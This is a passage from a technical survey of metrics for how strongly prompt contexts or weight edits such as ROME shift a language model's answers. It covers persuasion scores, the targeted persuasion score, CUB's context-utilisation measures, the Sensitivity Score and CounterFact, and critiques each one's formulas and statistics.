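A susceptibility score applies only to the set of contexts used to calculate it, and Du and colleagues warn that their set may not represent every use. The mix of contexts can greatly affect the score. For example, a model might answer Warsaw with certainty after all 594 statements about other countries, but switch with certainty to the city named in each of the six statements about Poland, which all name different cities. Each of those six contexts has a persuasion score of 6.4 nats, the highest possible with 600 contexts. The model's susceptibility score is still only about 0.07 nats, because the six contexts make up 1% of the average.

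The follow-up by Liu and colleagues shows that this problem occurs in practice. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 256 contexts per question, only eight of which named the entity. Those eight could have added only about 0.20 nats to the score, even if each had produced a different answer with certainty. The ten models' average scores on open questions were between 0.51 and 0.62 nats, so more than half of their measured susceptibility came from differences between contexts about something else. A high score on this test is therefore largely a sign that a model is easily distracted, rather than that it believes false claims about the subject of the question.

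Liu and colleagues also proposed a shortcut that needs no contexts. It calculates how sensitive the answer probabilities are to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the question inside the model. For Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, this cut the time for 48,800 questions from ten hours to 20 minutes. In the instruction-trained version, the rank correlation with the original score was 0.76 for open questions but only 0.47 for closed ones. The shortcut seems useful for surveying many open questions quickly, but researchers can't use it to find out how a model would respond to a particular kind of document.

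### What the first token leaves out

Du and colleagues used only next-token probabilities, so their persuasion score can be zero even when a context changes a model's answer from "New York" to "New Delhi". Grouping answers by their first token can't raise a KL divergence, so these scores are never higher than scores computed from complete outputs.

The probabilities of the next token can also change a lot when the model's answer stays the same. Without context, a model might continue "The capital of Poland is" with "a" or "located", and mention Warsaw only later in the sentence. After reading a sentence that names a capital directly, it may copy that form and write "Warsaw" immediately.

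This may help explain why the wording of the question matters so much. In the instruction-trained Llama 3 model, Liu and colleagues measured an average susceptibility of 0.27 for questions and 1.05 for unfinished sentences. Using complete outputs would not solve this problem by itself, because "Warsaw" and "The capital is Warsaw" are different strings with the same meaning. The coherent persuasion score in *DYNAMICQA* addresses this by accounting for the meaning of the whole output.

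## Measuring movement toward a chosen answer

The targeted persuasion score (TPS) measures how much a context moves a model's answer distribution toward a target answer. Nguyen and colleagues designed it because the persuasion score measures how much a distribution changed but not which answer became more likely. To use TPS, a researcher must choose the target answer and decide how far every other answer is from it.

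### The cost of moving probability

TPS uses the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If one distribution is a set of piles of earth and the other is the set of piles you want to end up with, the distance is the least work needed to turn the first set into the second. Work here means the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels.

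Suppose a model rates a film 3 or 6, each with probability 0.5, and the desired distribution is 4 or 7, each with probability 0.5. Moving the probability from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 7 gives a total movement of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Moving it from 3 to 7 and from 6 to 4 gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The distance is the smaller total, 1.

The persuasion score is based on KL divergence, which ignores how close one answer is to another. Moving probability from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count as a smaller change than moving it to "strongly disagree", but KL divergence treats the two alike. For this reason, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare models' answers with people's survey responses.

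TPS is the difference between two of these distances:

TPS = distance to the target without the context − distance to the target with the context

The score is positive when the context moves the model toward the target and negative when it moves the model away.

The target can be any distribution, but Nguyen and colleagues always used a single answer with a probability of 1 in their experiments. This makes the calculation easy, because all the probability on other answers has to move to that one answer, so there is no need to search for the best way to move it. The distance is then the sum over all answers of each answer's probability multiplied by its cost of moving to the target.

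### The gain in one answer's probability

The simplest version, which Nguyen and colleagues call BasicTPS, sets the distance from every wrong answer to the target at 1. The distance from the model's answer distribution to the target is then 1 minus the target's probability, and the score is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it.

In the Poland example, where both contexts promote London, Context A raises London's probability from 0.01 to 0.40 and scores 0.39. Context B leaves it at 0.01 and scores 0, although it had the higher persuasion score. The simplest version also distinguishes the two contexts about Austria's official language that both had a persuasion score of 1.39 nats. If the target is German, the context that raises German from 0.25 to 1 scores 0.75, and the one that makes the model answer English scores −0.25.

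Scores run from −1 to 1, but the highest possible score depends on the target's initial probability. If that probability is already 0.95, no context can score above 0.05. A low score can therefore mean that the context was weak or that the model already gave the target a high probability.

The paper's printed formula for this version swaps the two answers in its cost rule. Taken literally, it would give every context a score of zero, so anyone who programs this version should follow the paper's description in words.

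Nguyen and colleagues first tried the measure on 500 questions about official languages from the YAGO database. They put a false statement before each question, such as that Brazil's official language is French, and made the false language the target. Scores were generally higher when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct switched its top answer to the false language. This is more a check that the calculation works than evidence for the measure, since an answer can hardly become the top answer without gaining probability. The more useful result, described earlier, was that some contexts scored high without changing the top answer.

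### Ratings on a scale

On a rating scale, some wrong answers are closer to the target than others. For ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues define the distance between two ratings as their difference divided by 9, so the distance from one end of the scale to the other is 1.

Suppose the target is 9 and a context moves all of a model's probability from 3 to 7. The distance to the target falls from 6/9 to 2/9, so the TPS is 4/9, or 0.44. The simplest version gives 0, because the probability of 9 has not changed.

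When the target is at the top of the scale, this score is the rise in the model's average rating, divided by 9. It doesn't distinguish a model that always answers 7 from one that splits evenly between 5 and 9. When the target is in the middle, large changes can cancel out. If the target is 5 and the context moves the model's rating from 3 to 7, the score is 0 because both ratings are two points from the target.

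The formula also treats any output that isn't a rating as if it were already at the target, because Nguyen and colleagues set the cost of such outputs to zero. If a model was sure of a 3 and a context made it refuse to rate the film, the formula as written would give 0.67, a higher score than for a context that moved the model to a 7. A researcher can avoid this problem by giving such outputs the highest cost or by reporting how much probability they receive.

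### Answers with similar meanings

Most answers don't lie on a scale. For these, Nguyen and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measure the distance between two answers as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge.

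This makes the calculation automatic, but the result depends on which answers the embedding model treats as alike. The Poland example shows how large the effect can be. One embedding model might put Warsaw nearer to London, perhaps because both are capitals, while another puts Kraków nearer. In each case, the nearer city is at a distance of 0.6 from London, and every other wrong answer is at a distance of 1.

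| | All wrong answers cost 1 | Warsaw nearer to London | Kraków nearer to London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Context B | 0 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Context B changes the model's answer from Warsaw to Kraków. The costs determine whether this change counts as movement toward London, away from it or neither, even though the model's output is the same in all three cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the semantic version on 100 words from the dictionary database WordNet, each with four senses, and used GPT-5 to write 100 sentences for each sense. The model being tested had to choose among the four definitions, first without a sentence and then with one. For "run", it put 93% of its probability on "moving fast on foot" before it saw a sentence. A sentence about a batter scoring a run in the fifth inning should shift that probability to the baseball definition.

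For 369 of the 400 senses, the score toward the intended definition was significantly above zero. Some low scores probably came from senses the model already favored. For "backbone", sentences about a central source of support raised that definition's probability by only 0.008, while sentences for each of the other three senses raised the matching definition's probability by more than 0.9.

The semantic scores were lower than the simple ones when the intended definition resembled the one the model had started with. The closer the two definitions were, the larger the gap between the scores, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between gap and distance across the 100 words. This follows almost directly from the formula, and it doesn't show that the embedding model's distances match people's judgments of which definitions are close.

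Sentences using "beginning" to mean the act of starting something raised that definition's probability by 0.994 on average, nearly the largest change possible, yet the semantic score was only 0.042. Such a low score seems reasonable if the task is to find the general topic of a sentence, but it misses nearly all of the effect if the task is to choose the right dictionary entry. It therefore makes sense to report the simple score alongside the semantic one.

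The choice of distance measure can also affect comparisons between methods. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares ways of using a model to match the distribution of people's answers. Its main results use total variation, which measures how much probability is misplaced but not how far. With an ordinal Wasserstein distance instead, the paper's own method still came first in 29 of 36 comparisons, but its lead over the model's raw probabilities shrank. Those raw probabilities were mostly on a single option, usually next to the one people chose most often, and the Wasserstein distance penalizes near misses less than distant ones.

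### Film reviews

Nguyen and colleagues used the rating version to study contexts with conflicting evidence. They chose 1,000 films from the IMDb review dataset, had ChatGPT write positive and negative reviews of them, and asked models to rate each film.

The first experiment tested how the effect of reviews changes with their number. Films Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already rated above 4.5 on average got between one and ten negative reviews, with a target rating of 0. Films it rated below 4.5 got positive reviews, with a target rating of 9. With few reviews, the negative ones had more effect. As the number rose, the effect of positive reviews grew slightly while that of negative reviews stayed about the same, so the difference disappeared. Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern.

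The two groups contain different films, so the ratings in one group may have had more room to move than those in the other. This probably isn't the main explanation, since that difference should still have shown up with ten reviews. But ChatGPT may have written harsher criticism than praise, and a single harsh review may already have taken the rating as low as it would go. The result is therefore weak evidence that models generally give more weight to bad news.

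The second experiment compared the score for a set of four to ten reviews with the average score of the same reviews shown one at a time. When all the reviews agreed, the two were about equal. When up to a third of them disagreed with the rest, the whole set moved the rating further toward the majority's view than the average predicted, so the dissenting reviews had less influence in a group than alone.

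Nguyen and colleagues had put those dissenting reviews in the middle of the set, and their third experiment suggests that their position matters. The experiment gave models nine positive reviews in a fixed order and placed one negative review in each of the ten possible positions in turn. Earlier research on retrieved documents found that models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, an effect called "lost in the middle".

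For each film, the researchers compared the scores at the ten positions and flagged any that were more than three times the typical deviation from the median. In all four sizes of Qwen2.5 tested, the negative review lowered the score more when it came first or last, and the effect was clearest in the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters. The top answers did not show this pattern, and the simplest version of TPS showed it less clearly than the rating version. The effect also appeared in a Llama model but not in Gemma 7B.

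This is the best evidence that TPS can detect something that counting changed answers misses. However, it shows only how often a position stood out, without giving the size of the difference. If a film's scores hardly vary across the ten orders, even a tiny difference counts as unusual. A developer deciding whether to reorder retrieved documents would also need to know the average change in the rating.

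### Political annotation

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, and they often put long definitions in the prompt so that the model will label as an expert would. They can use TPS to test whether the definitions work by setting the expert's label as the target. In this test, unlike those with false statements, a higher score means a better answer, at least if the experts are right.

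Nguyen and colleagues used sentences from British party manifestos that experts had rated on a five-point scale from left to right. They kept the sentences on which at least three experts largely agreed, 785 about social policy and 3,623 about economic policy. They then measured how far two additions to a basic prompt moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward the experts' average rating, rounded to a whole number.

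| Added to the prompt | Average TPS, social sentences | Average TPS, economic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed definitions of left and right | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Five sentences with expert labels | 0.062 | −0.072 |

The definitions barely helped on average, and the five examples moved the model away from the experts on economic policy. If a score of 1 means the full width of the scale, as it does for the film ratings, 0.016 is about 0.06 of a point. The examples were a single random sample, so others might have worked better.

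Scores varied much more between sentences than the average would suggest. For the definitions on social policy, the paper reports a variance of 0.095 and describes the average of 0.011 as significantly different from zero. These claims are inconsistent, because with that variance an average this small over 785 sentences could easily be chance. They would be consistent if 0.095 were the standard deviation, which would still be much larger than the average.

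The definitions look better when judged by the model's root-mean-square error on social sentences, which fell from 0.99 to 0.88 points. This measure gives large errors extra weight, so the definitions may have corrected some bad mistakes while slightly worsening other labels. Sentences that the model already labels correctly and confidently also hold down the average TPS, because their TPS can barely rise above zero. Someone choosing a prompt should probably look at the error first and use TPS to find the sentences that the prompt made worse.

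### What TPS requires

TPS needs a finite list of possible answers, which is easy to provide for ratings and multiple-choice questions but not for essays or summaries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sorting free-form answers into groups with similar meanings, but they did not test this.

Their definition covers answers of any length, but in the experiments they used only next-token probabilities to save computation. This works well for ratings from 0 to 9, since each is a single digit, but less well for official languages, because the names of two languages can begin with the same token.

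TPS also requires access to probabilities, but repeated sampling can partly substitute for them. The score for a target of 9 depends only on the average rating, so a researcher can ask for the rating 100 times with the context and 100 times without it, at temperature 1, and compare the averages. If a model's ratings typically vary by about one point, each average will be accurate to within about 0.2 points.

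### Two scores in CUB

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses both a count and a probability measure on the same items, so its results show how often the choice between them matters. CUB is a benchmark for techniques that change how much a model relies on its context. Its questions come from three datasets: simple factual sentences to complete (CounterFact), search questions (Natural Questions) and claims to fact-check (DRUID). Each context supports the correct answer, conflicts with what the model learned, or is irrelevant.

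The first measure, binary context utilisation (BCU), uses only the model's top answer. A model scores 1 if it gives the context's answer when the context is relevant, or keeps its prior answer when the context is irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. On conflicting contexts, the average BCU therefore equals the context-following rate.

The second, continuous context utilisation (CCU), measures the change in one answer's probability as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. The answer measured is the context's answer for relevant contexts and the prior answer for irrelevant ones.

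- If the probability rises: CCU = (probability with context − probability without) / (1 − probability without)
- If it falls: CCU = (probability with context − probability without) / probability without

The result is always between −1 and 1. Here is how the measures compare for a context that promotes London, assuming that Warsaw has most of the remaining probability:

| London's probability, without and with the context | BCU | CCU | Simplest TPS |
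|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.40 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 to 0.01 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.01 |

CCU corrects for the limited room for increase when a model is already confident in an answer, as the second row shows, but it exaggerates small falls in the probability of an unlikely answer. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 scores close to 0, while a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 scores −0.50. If the context causes this rise on one question and this fall on another, the average CCU is about −0.24, even though the total probability of the context's answers hasn't changed.

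BCU has a different weakness. It doesn't compare the model's answer with relevant context to the answer the model would have given anyway. In the second row, the model gets the maximum score for an answer it already favored.

Hagström and colleagues found that the two measures mostly showed the same trends, except for a group of instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models that they had trained further to use relevant contexts. These models scored especially low on CCU. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the extra training had made the context's answers more likely even without the context. For instance, if a context raises an answer's probability to 0.95, CCU is 0.90 when the probability started at 0.50 but only 0.17 when it started at 0.94, while BCU is 1 both times. If they are right, the low CCU reflects what the models had learned before reading the context, and doesn't show that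 they followed it less.

Averaging over kinds of context can hide more than the choice between BCU and CCU does. One technique switches off the parts of the network that seem to recall facts from training. On CounterFact, it raised the BCU of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.0% to 96.3% for conflicting contexts and lowered it from 79.0% to 16.7% for irrelevant ones, but the overall average only changed from 70.5% to 70.3%. A developer who saw only the average would conclude that the technique did nothing, even though it made the model much easier to persuade and distract.

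The scores for irrelevant contexts also depend on the contexts being irrelevant. For 244 of the irrelevant-context items from Natural Questions (about 14%), at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the context. Some of the contexts revealed the answer. For example, when a question asked for the name of the grim reaper's weapon and the context was the heading "Scythe", a model that used the context to correct its answer scored 0.

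Like other counts, BCU works without probabilities, so Hagström and colleagues could calculate it, but not CCU, for Cohere's commercial model Command A.

### Dividing by a very small number

CCU stays within its limits because a probability can't fall by more than it started with. Other ways of adjusting for a model's starting point don't have this protection. Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, proposed a score called Normalized Context Utilization, which measures how much of a model's uncertainty about the correct answer a context removes:

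(uncertainty without context − uncertainty with context) / (uncertainty without context + 0.00001)

Uncertainty here is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over its tokens. The small constant prevents division by zero. Any result below 0 then becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1.

The formula works well when the model starts out unsure. If the probability of a one-token answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the uncertainty falls from 0.693 to 0.105, and the score is 0.85. But if the probability starts at 0.99999 and falls to 0.9, the score before clipping is about −5,270, even though the model's top answer stays the same and both CCU and the simplest TPS are about −0.10.

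This happened in Or's own results, where GPT-4o-mini's average score was 0.777 with clipping and −7,779 without it. As Or acknowledges, the second figure is an artefact of dividing by an uncertainty close to zero. A few items may have produced most of it. If the correct answer goes from near certainty to a probability of 0.7%, the formula gives about −500,000, so fewer than 50 such items among 3,000 would produce an average that low. The size of the average also depends on the constant. If the constant were 0.0001, each of those items would count for about a tenth as much.

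Clipping negative scores to 0 makes the average look reasonable but hides harm, because a context that leads the model away from a correct answer scores the same as one with no effect. It would be safer to report the unclipped difference in uncertainty, or the change in the answer's probability, along with the share of items on which the context made the correct answer less likely.

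## Scoring answers by the difficulty of the fact

The measures described so far give every question the same weight. But a model may accept a plausible claim about an obscure village more readily than an absurd one about France. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, tried to allow for this with the Sensitivity Score, which gives a model more points for adopting the context's answer on questions where they expect more resistance.

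They rank each item on three features and add up the ranks, which gives a difficulty between 3 and 7.

| Feature | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between new and old answer | Same kind of thing (Afghanistan's capital is Kandahar) | Different kind of thing (Afghanistan's capital is Michael Jackson) | None |
| Detail of the context | One sentence | A paragraph with evidence and reasoning | None |
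| Popularity of the subject | Up to about 1,000 appearances in a large text collection | About 1,000 to 100,000 | More than about 100,000 |

Wang and colleagues call the first feature the degree of perturbation, which is minor at rank 1 and major at rank 2. The score is then:

Sensitivity Score = 100 × total difficulty of the items where the model gives the context's answer / total difficulty of all items

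Suppose a test has four items with difficulties 3, 3, 7 and 7, for a total of 20 points. One model adopts the context's answer on the two easy items, earns 6 of the 20 points and scores 30. Another adopts it on the two hard items, earns 14 points and scores 70. Both have a context-following rate of 50%.

The denominator in the paper's printed formula appears to use the wrong set of items. It sums the difficulty of only the items where the model gave the context's answer. The numerator is the same sum, so any model that adopted at least one answer would score 100. The paper's text describes the denominator as the total for the whole dataset, and the published results fit that description. For one model with a reported score of 38.13, combining the rates for each rank gives about 38.15, assuming that the ranks contain equal numbers of items.

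### Building the items

Wang and colleagues took questions from PopQA and from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that combine several facts. They kept only the questions that the target model answered correctly in a closed-book check.

GPT-4o-mini then produced the false answers and wrote contexts to support them. For the one-sentence contexts, it was told to write facts from a parallel world. One example it received was an announcement by scientists that France's longest river is called Yellow Elephant.

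The researchers measured each subject's popularity by counting how often it appears in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte text collection, and divided the subjects into thirds. This count only approximates what the tested models saw in training, because their developers have not published the training text. In the test, each model chose between the context's answer and its original answer.

### Results by rank

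The table shows how often two models chose the answer given in the context without steering or special instructions. The overall rate is the average of the minor and major perturbation rates. Both models date from 2024, so these results are historical.

| | Llama-3-70B, MuSiQue | Qwen2.5-72B, MuSiQue | Llama-3-70B, PopQA | Qwen2.5-72B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor perturbation | 64.85% | 69.85% | 52.04% | 66.15% |
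| Major perturbation | 20.17% | 23.71% | 23.62% | 28.59% |
| One sentence | 55.08% | 57.29% | 52.21% | 60.60% |
| Paragraph | 30.00% | 36.32% | 23.48% | 34.18% |
| Low popularity | 49.44% | 53.00% | 43.14% | 51.67% |
| Middle popularity | 42.63% | 47.54% | 37.29% | 47.83% |
| High popularity | 35.71% | 40.04% | 33.22% | 42.79% |
| Overall rate | 42.5% | 46.8% | 37.8% | 47.4% |
| Sensitivity Score | 38.13 | 42.58 | 34.32 | 43.59 |

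All three features had the expected effect, but popularity had the smallest. The Sensitivity Score is about four points below the overall rate in each column because the models adopted answers more often on easy items than on hard ones.

Weighting by difficulty hardly changed how the methods ranked. Wang and colleagues tested six set-ups on each model and dataset: the unsteered model, an instruction to follow the context, two existing methods that adjust token probabilities, and two versions of their own steering method. The six ranked in the same order by overall rate and by Sensitivity Score in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama-3-70B on MuSiQue, where the instruction had a slightly higher rate than the simpler version of steering (57.3% against 56.8%) but a slightly lower score (53.10 against 53.96).

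Differences this small could easily be chance. The published percentages are consistent with a set of about 1,360 MuSiQue items, so a rate near 42% has a margin of error of at least 2.6 points either way. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) published with their paper, Wang and colleagues say they did not report error bars because of "limited computational resources". But a researcher can calculate a margin of error from the answers already collected, without running the models again.

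Comparisons between models also need care, because the closed-book check can leave each model with different questions. Gemma-2-27B scored 59.01 on MuSiQue and Llama-3-70B scored 38.13, but Gemma's percentages are consistent with a different set of about 940 questions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in questions.

### Turning context sensitivity up and down

One way to test a measure is to change the thing it measures by a controlled amount and check that the result changes with it. The steering method that Wang and colleagues designed the score to evaluate makes this possible. They trained two small models, called proxies, one to follow the context and the other to resist it. While the large model writes, software runs all three models on the same text and adjusts the large model's score for each possible next token:

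adjusted score = large model's score + α × (following proxy's score − resisting proxy's score)

The software then converts the adjusted scores into probabilities. The setting α controls the strength and direction of the adjustment. A positive value favors the context, a negative value favors parametric knowledge, and zero leaves the large model's output unchanged.

Suppose Kandahar and Kabul are the only possible answers, and the large model's score for Kabul is 2 points higher. This gives Kandahar a probability of 0.12. If the difference between the proxies favors Kandahar by 3 points, an α of 0.5 raises that probability to 0.38, an α of 1 raises it to 0.73, and an α of −1 lowers it to less than 0.01, all without changing the large model's weights.

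The results followed the dose closely. The clearest figures are for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older commercial model whose developer exposed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. The table shows its performance on the conflict items:

| α | MuSiQue, Llama proxies | PopQA, Qwen proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.24 | 56.56 |
| 0.5 | 60.38 | 75.07 |
| 0.7 | 66.36 | 84.67 |
| 1.0 | 76.32 | 90.89 |
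| 1.5 | 87.79 | 93.58 |
| 2.0 | 93.45 | 94.73 |

Negative doses also worked. On MuSiQue, setting α to −2 lowered the Sensitivity Score by 15.9 points for Llama-3-70B and 32.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* that the method also worked on four smaller models that answered in their own words. It raised the share of answers that gave only the context's answer by 4.9 to 13.0 points, depending on the model and dataset. In the original tests on Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it had raised the Sensitivity Score by 28.6 to 48.7 points. The models, questions and answer formats all differ, so it isn't clear why the later gains were smaller.

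These results show that the Sensitivity Score moves in the right direction when context sensitivity changes. They don't show that the difficulty weights improve the score, since an unweighted context-following rate would have passed the same test.

The proxies' training may also have led the pair to favor far-fetched answers, which score higher. The examples for the context-following proxy used the wrong answer least related to the correct one, while those for the resisting proxy used the most closely related wrong answer. On MuSiQue, steering raised Llama-3-70B's rate by 40 points for major perturbations and 13 for minor ones, but the rate for minor ones had less room to rise, so this explanation is only a possibility.

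Steering lowers performance on other tasks. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Its accuracy was 86.45% without steering, 85.22% with α at 1, 83.06% with α at 2 and 85.00% with α at −2. The drop was larger on questions that require combining facts from several documents, where the share of exactly correct answers fell from 54.50% to 46.62% with α at 2. A developer who wants a model to follow documents more closely should probably try moderate settings first and check its performance on ordinary tasks.

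### Equal steps with unequal effects

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues validated the scale by grouping the items by difficulty, and found that Llama-3-70B gave the context's answer less often as difficulty rose. This supports the overall order of the scale for one model, but not the assumption that each step up in rank should be worth one point.

The steps have very different effects. For Llama-3-70B on MuSiQue, moving from rank 1 to rank 2 lowered the rate by about 45 points for perturbation and 25 for detail, while each step in popularity lowered it by only about 7. Popularity still contributes the most to the difficulty total because it has three ranks instead of two.

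Two items with the same difficulty can be very different. A minor perturbation in one sentence about a very popular subject has a difficulty of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and a major perturbation in a paragraph about an obscure subject has a difficulty of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If the effects of the three features add up, Llama-3-70B would adopt the context's answer about 70% of the time on the first item and 15% on the second.

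Wang and colleagues' explanation of the perturbation effect seems to contradict their results. They write that a large change creates an obvious conflict, while a small one is more confusing and makes it harder for the model to choose. But their ranks treat large changes as harder, and the models adopted small changes much more often (64.85% versus 20.17%). The explanation could make sense if "harder to choose" means that the answers are split more evenly, as they were for small changes. It seems simpler to suppose that the models adopted small changes more often because they are more believable, as Kandahar is a more plausible capital than Michael Jackson.

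The captions for the two prompts that generate the false answers also appear to be swapped. The caption for slight changes is on the prompt that produces answers like Michael Jackson. This is probably a slip, but anyone reusing the dataset should check which items have which rank.

The ranking of detail is less certain, because other studies found the opposite effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a one-sentence claim with a coherent passage made the context's answer more probable in all 31 models they tested. Lou and colleagues also found that models followed the context more often when the evidence for it was stronger.

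The disagreement may arise because many of the paragraphs written for the Sensitivity Score defend absurd answers. A longer argument that Afghanistan's capital is Michael Jackson may give a model more reasons to reject the claim. Comparing sentences with paragraphs separately for minor and major perturbations would test this, but the published table reports each feature on its own. If detail makes believable claims easier to accept, the score gives extra points for the easier items.

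### Estimating difficulty from the answers

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates an item's difficulty from test-takers' answers instead of assigning it in advance. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5, so a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination measures how sharply the chance of success changes around that point. For a conflict test, ability would be the model's tendency to follow the context, and difficulty would be the item's resistance to change.

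Under this approach, if all items in the four-item example have the same discrimination, two models that each adopt two answers get the same ability estimate, whichever two they adopt. If discrimination varies, more discriminating items count more, regardless of difficulty. Difficulty still matters when models answer different items, because adopting half the answers on a hard test indicates more sensitivity than adopting half on an easy one.

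The theory also gives a reason to be suspicious of the model that scored 70, which accepts the two hardest changes but rejects the two easiest. It may be guessing, or the difficulty ranks may not suit it.

Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that discrimination varies between items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) rejects the hypothesis of equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks it examines, and the values vary roughly tenfold within each. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that some mathematics subjects in MMLU are relatively difficult but separate strong models from weak ones less well than other subjects. Neither paper's result concerns knowledge conflicts, but both make it risky to assume that harder items deserve more weight.

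However, estimating difficulty this way requires answers from many models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used results from 102 models to estimate difficulty and discrimination on six benchmarks. Assigned ranks take much less work to produce and can be used even when a researcher has only one model to test.

### Two options and no partial credit

The Sensitivity Score still counts each item as a success or a failure, so like other counts it misses shifts in probability that leave the model's choice unchanged.

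Because the model has only two options, random guessing would score about 50 on average. Without steering, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B scored between 34 and 44, so they tended to keep their original answers. Anything that makes such a model choose more randomly will therefore raise its score toward 50. More random choices can't explain the steered models' scores of 66 to 92, but they might explain smaller gains, such as the rise from 20% to 39% on major perturbations when Llama-3-70B was told to follow the context.

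The two-option format also leaves out answers that mention both claims or neither. When Lou and colleagues let four unsteered models answer freely, such answers made up 12% to 17% of responses on one dataset and 26% to 29% on another.

A researcher could give partial credit by multiplying each item's difficulty by the probability the model gives the context's option. A model that gave that option a probability of 0.4 on all four items in the example would score 40 instead of 0. A researcher could also combine partial credit with estimated difficulties, since *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* fits an item response model to answer probabilities as well as to right and wrong answers.

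## Measuring edits made to a model's weights

A knowledge edit changes a model's answer by altering its weights instead of its prompt. Researchers test an edit much as they test a contradicting sentence in the prompt, by checking whether the new answer has become more likely than the old one. But an edit to the weights persists across all later conversations, so they also check whether the new answer holds when the question is reworded and whether the edit has made answers about other facts worse.

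### How a weight edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a widely used method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single weight matrix in one of the model's middle layers. To make GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the numbers that enter the matrix at the last token of the name. This list of numbers is the key, k.
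2. Search for an output of the matrix, the value v, that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris" but hardly changes what it predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that k produces v, while disturbing its outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

new matrix = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the old matrix, and C summarizes the keys the model produces when it processes Wikipedia text. When the new matrix multiplies k, the added term equals v − Wk, the gap between the old output and the desired one, so the result is v. For a key that has little in common with k, the added term is close to zero.

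Meng and colleagues chose the layer by experiment. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored the network's internal states one at a time. Restoring one middle-layer state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact near that point. However, *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) cites later work in which this kind of tracing poorly predicted where an edit would succeed.

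A ROME edit makes a narrow change that works in one direction, so changing how the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names for Seattle.

### The CounterFact measures

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 facts, each paired with a false replacement. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates the measures with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome:

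- **Efficacy score:** the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, here Rome against Paris after "The Eiffel Tower is in".
- **Efficacy magnitude:** the new answer's probability minus the old one's, averaged over the same prompts.
- **Paraphrase score:** the efficacy test repeated with other wordings, such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is". This measures generalization.
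- **Neighborhood score:** the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the original answer is still ahead. The Louvre, for instance, should stay in Paris. This measures specificity.

The last two scores also have magnitudes. The table shows some of Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL, with scores in percent and magnitudes in percentage points. Fine-tuning here means training one layer further on the new fact. MEND uses a second network to compute the weight changes.

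| | Efficacy (magnitude) | Paraphrase (magnitude) | Neighborhood (magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 (−4.8) | 24.7 (−5.0) | 78.1 (5.0) |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 (98.8) | 87.9 (46.6) | 40.4 (−6.2) |
| MEND | 99.1 (70.9) | 65.4 (12.2) | 37.9 (−11.6) |
| ROME | 100.0 (97.9) | 96.4 (62.7) | 75.4 (4.2) |

The three methods have nearly the same efficacy scores, but the other columns show why ROME attracted attention. ROME's neighborhood score of 75.4 is better than it looks, because the model scored only 78.1 before any editing.

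In that row, the true answer's probability before editing was on average only 4.8 points higher than the false one's, because GPT-2 XL gave most of its probability to other continuations. On a typical item, an edit could therefore pass the efficacy test by raising the new answer's probability by a few points.

Meng and colleagues combine the three scores using the harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down sharply. A different editor, trained on CounterFact, scored 99.9 for efficacy, 95.8 for paraphrases and 6.9 for neighbors. Its ordinary average is 67.5, but its harmonic mean is 18.1, which is a fairer score because its edits also change the answers for nearly all neighbors.

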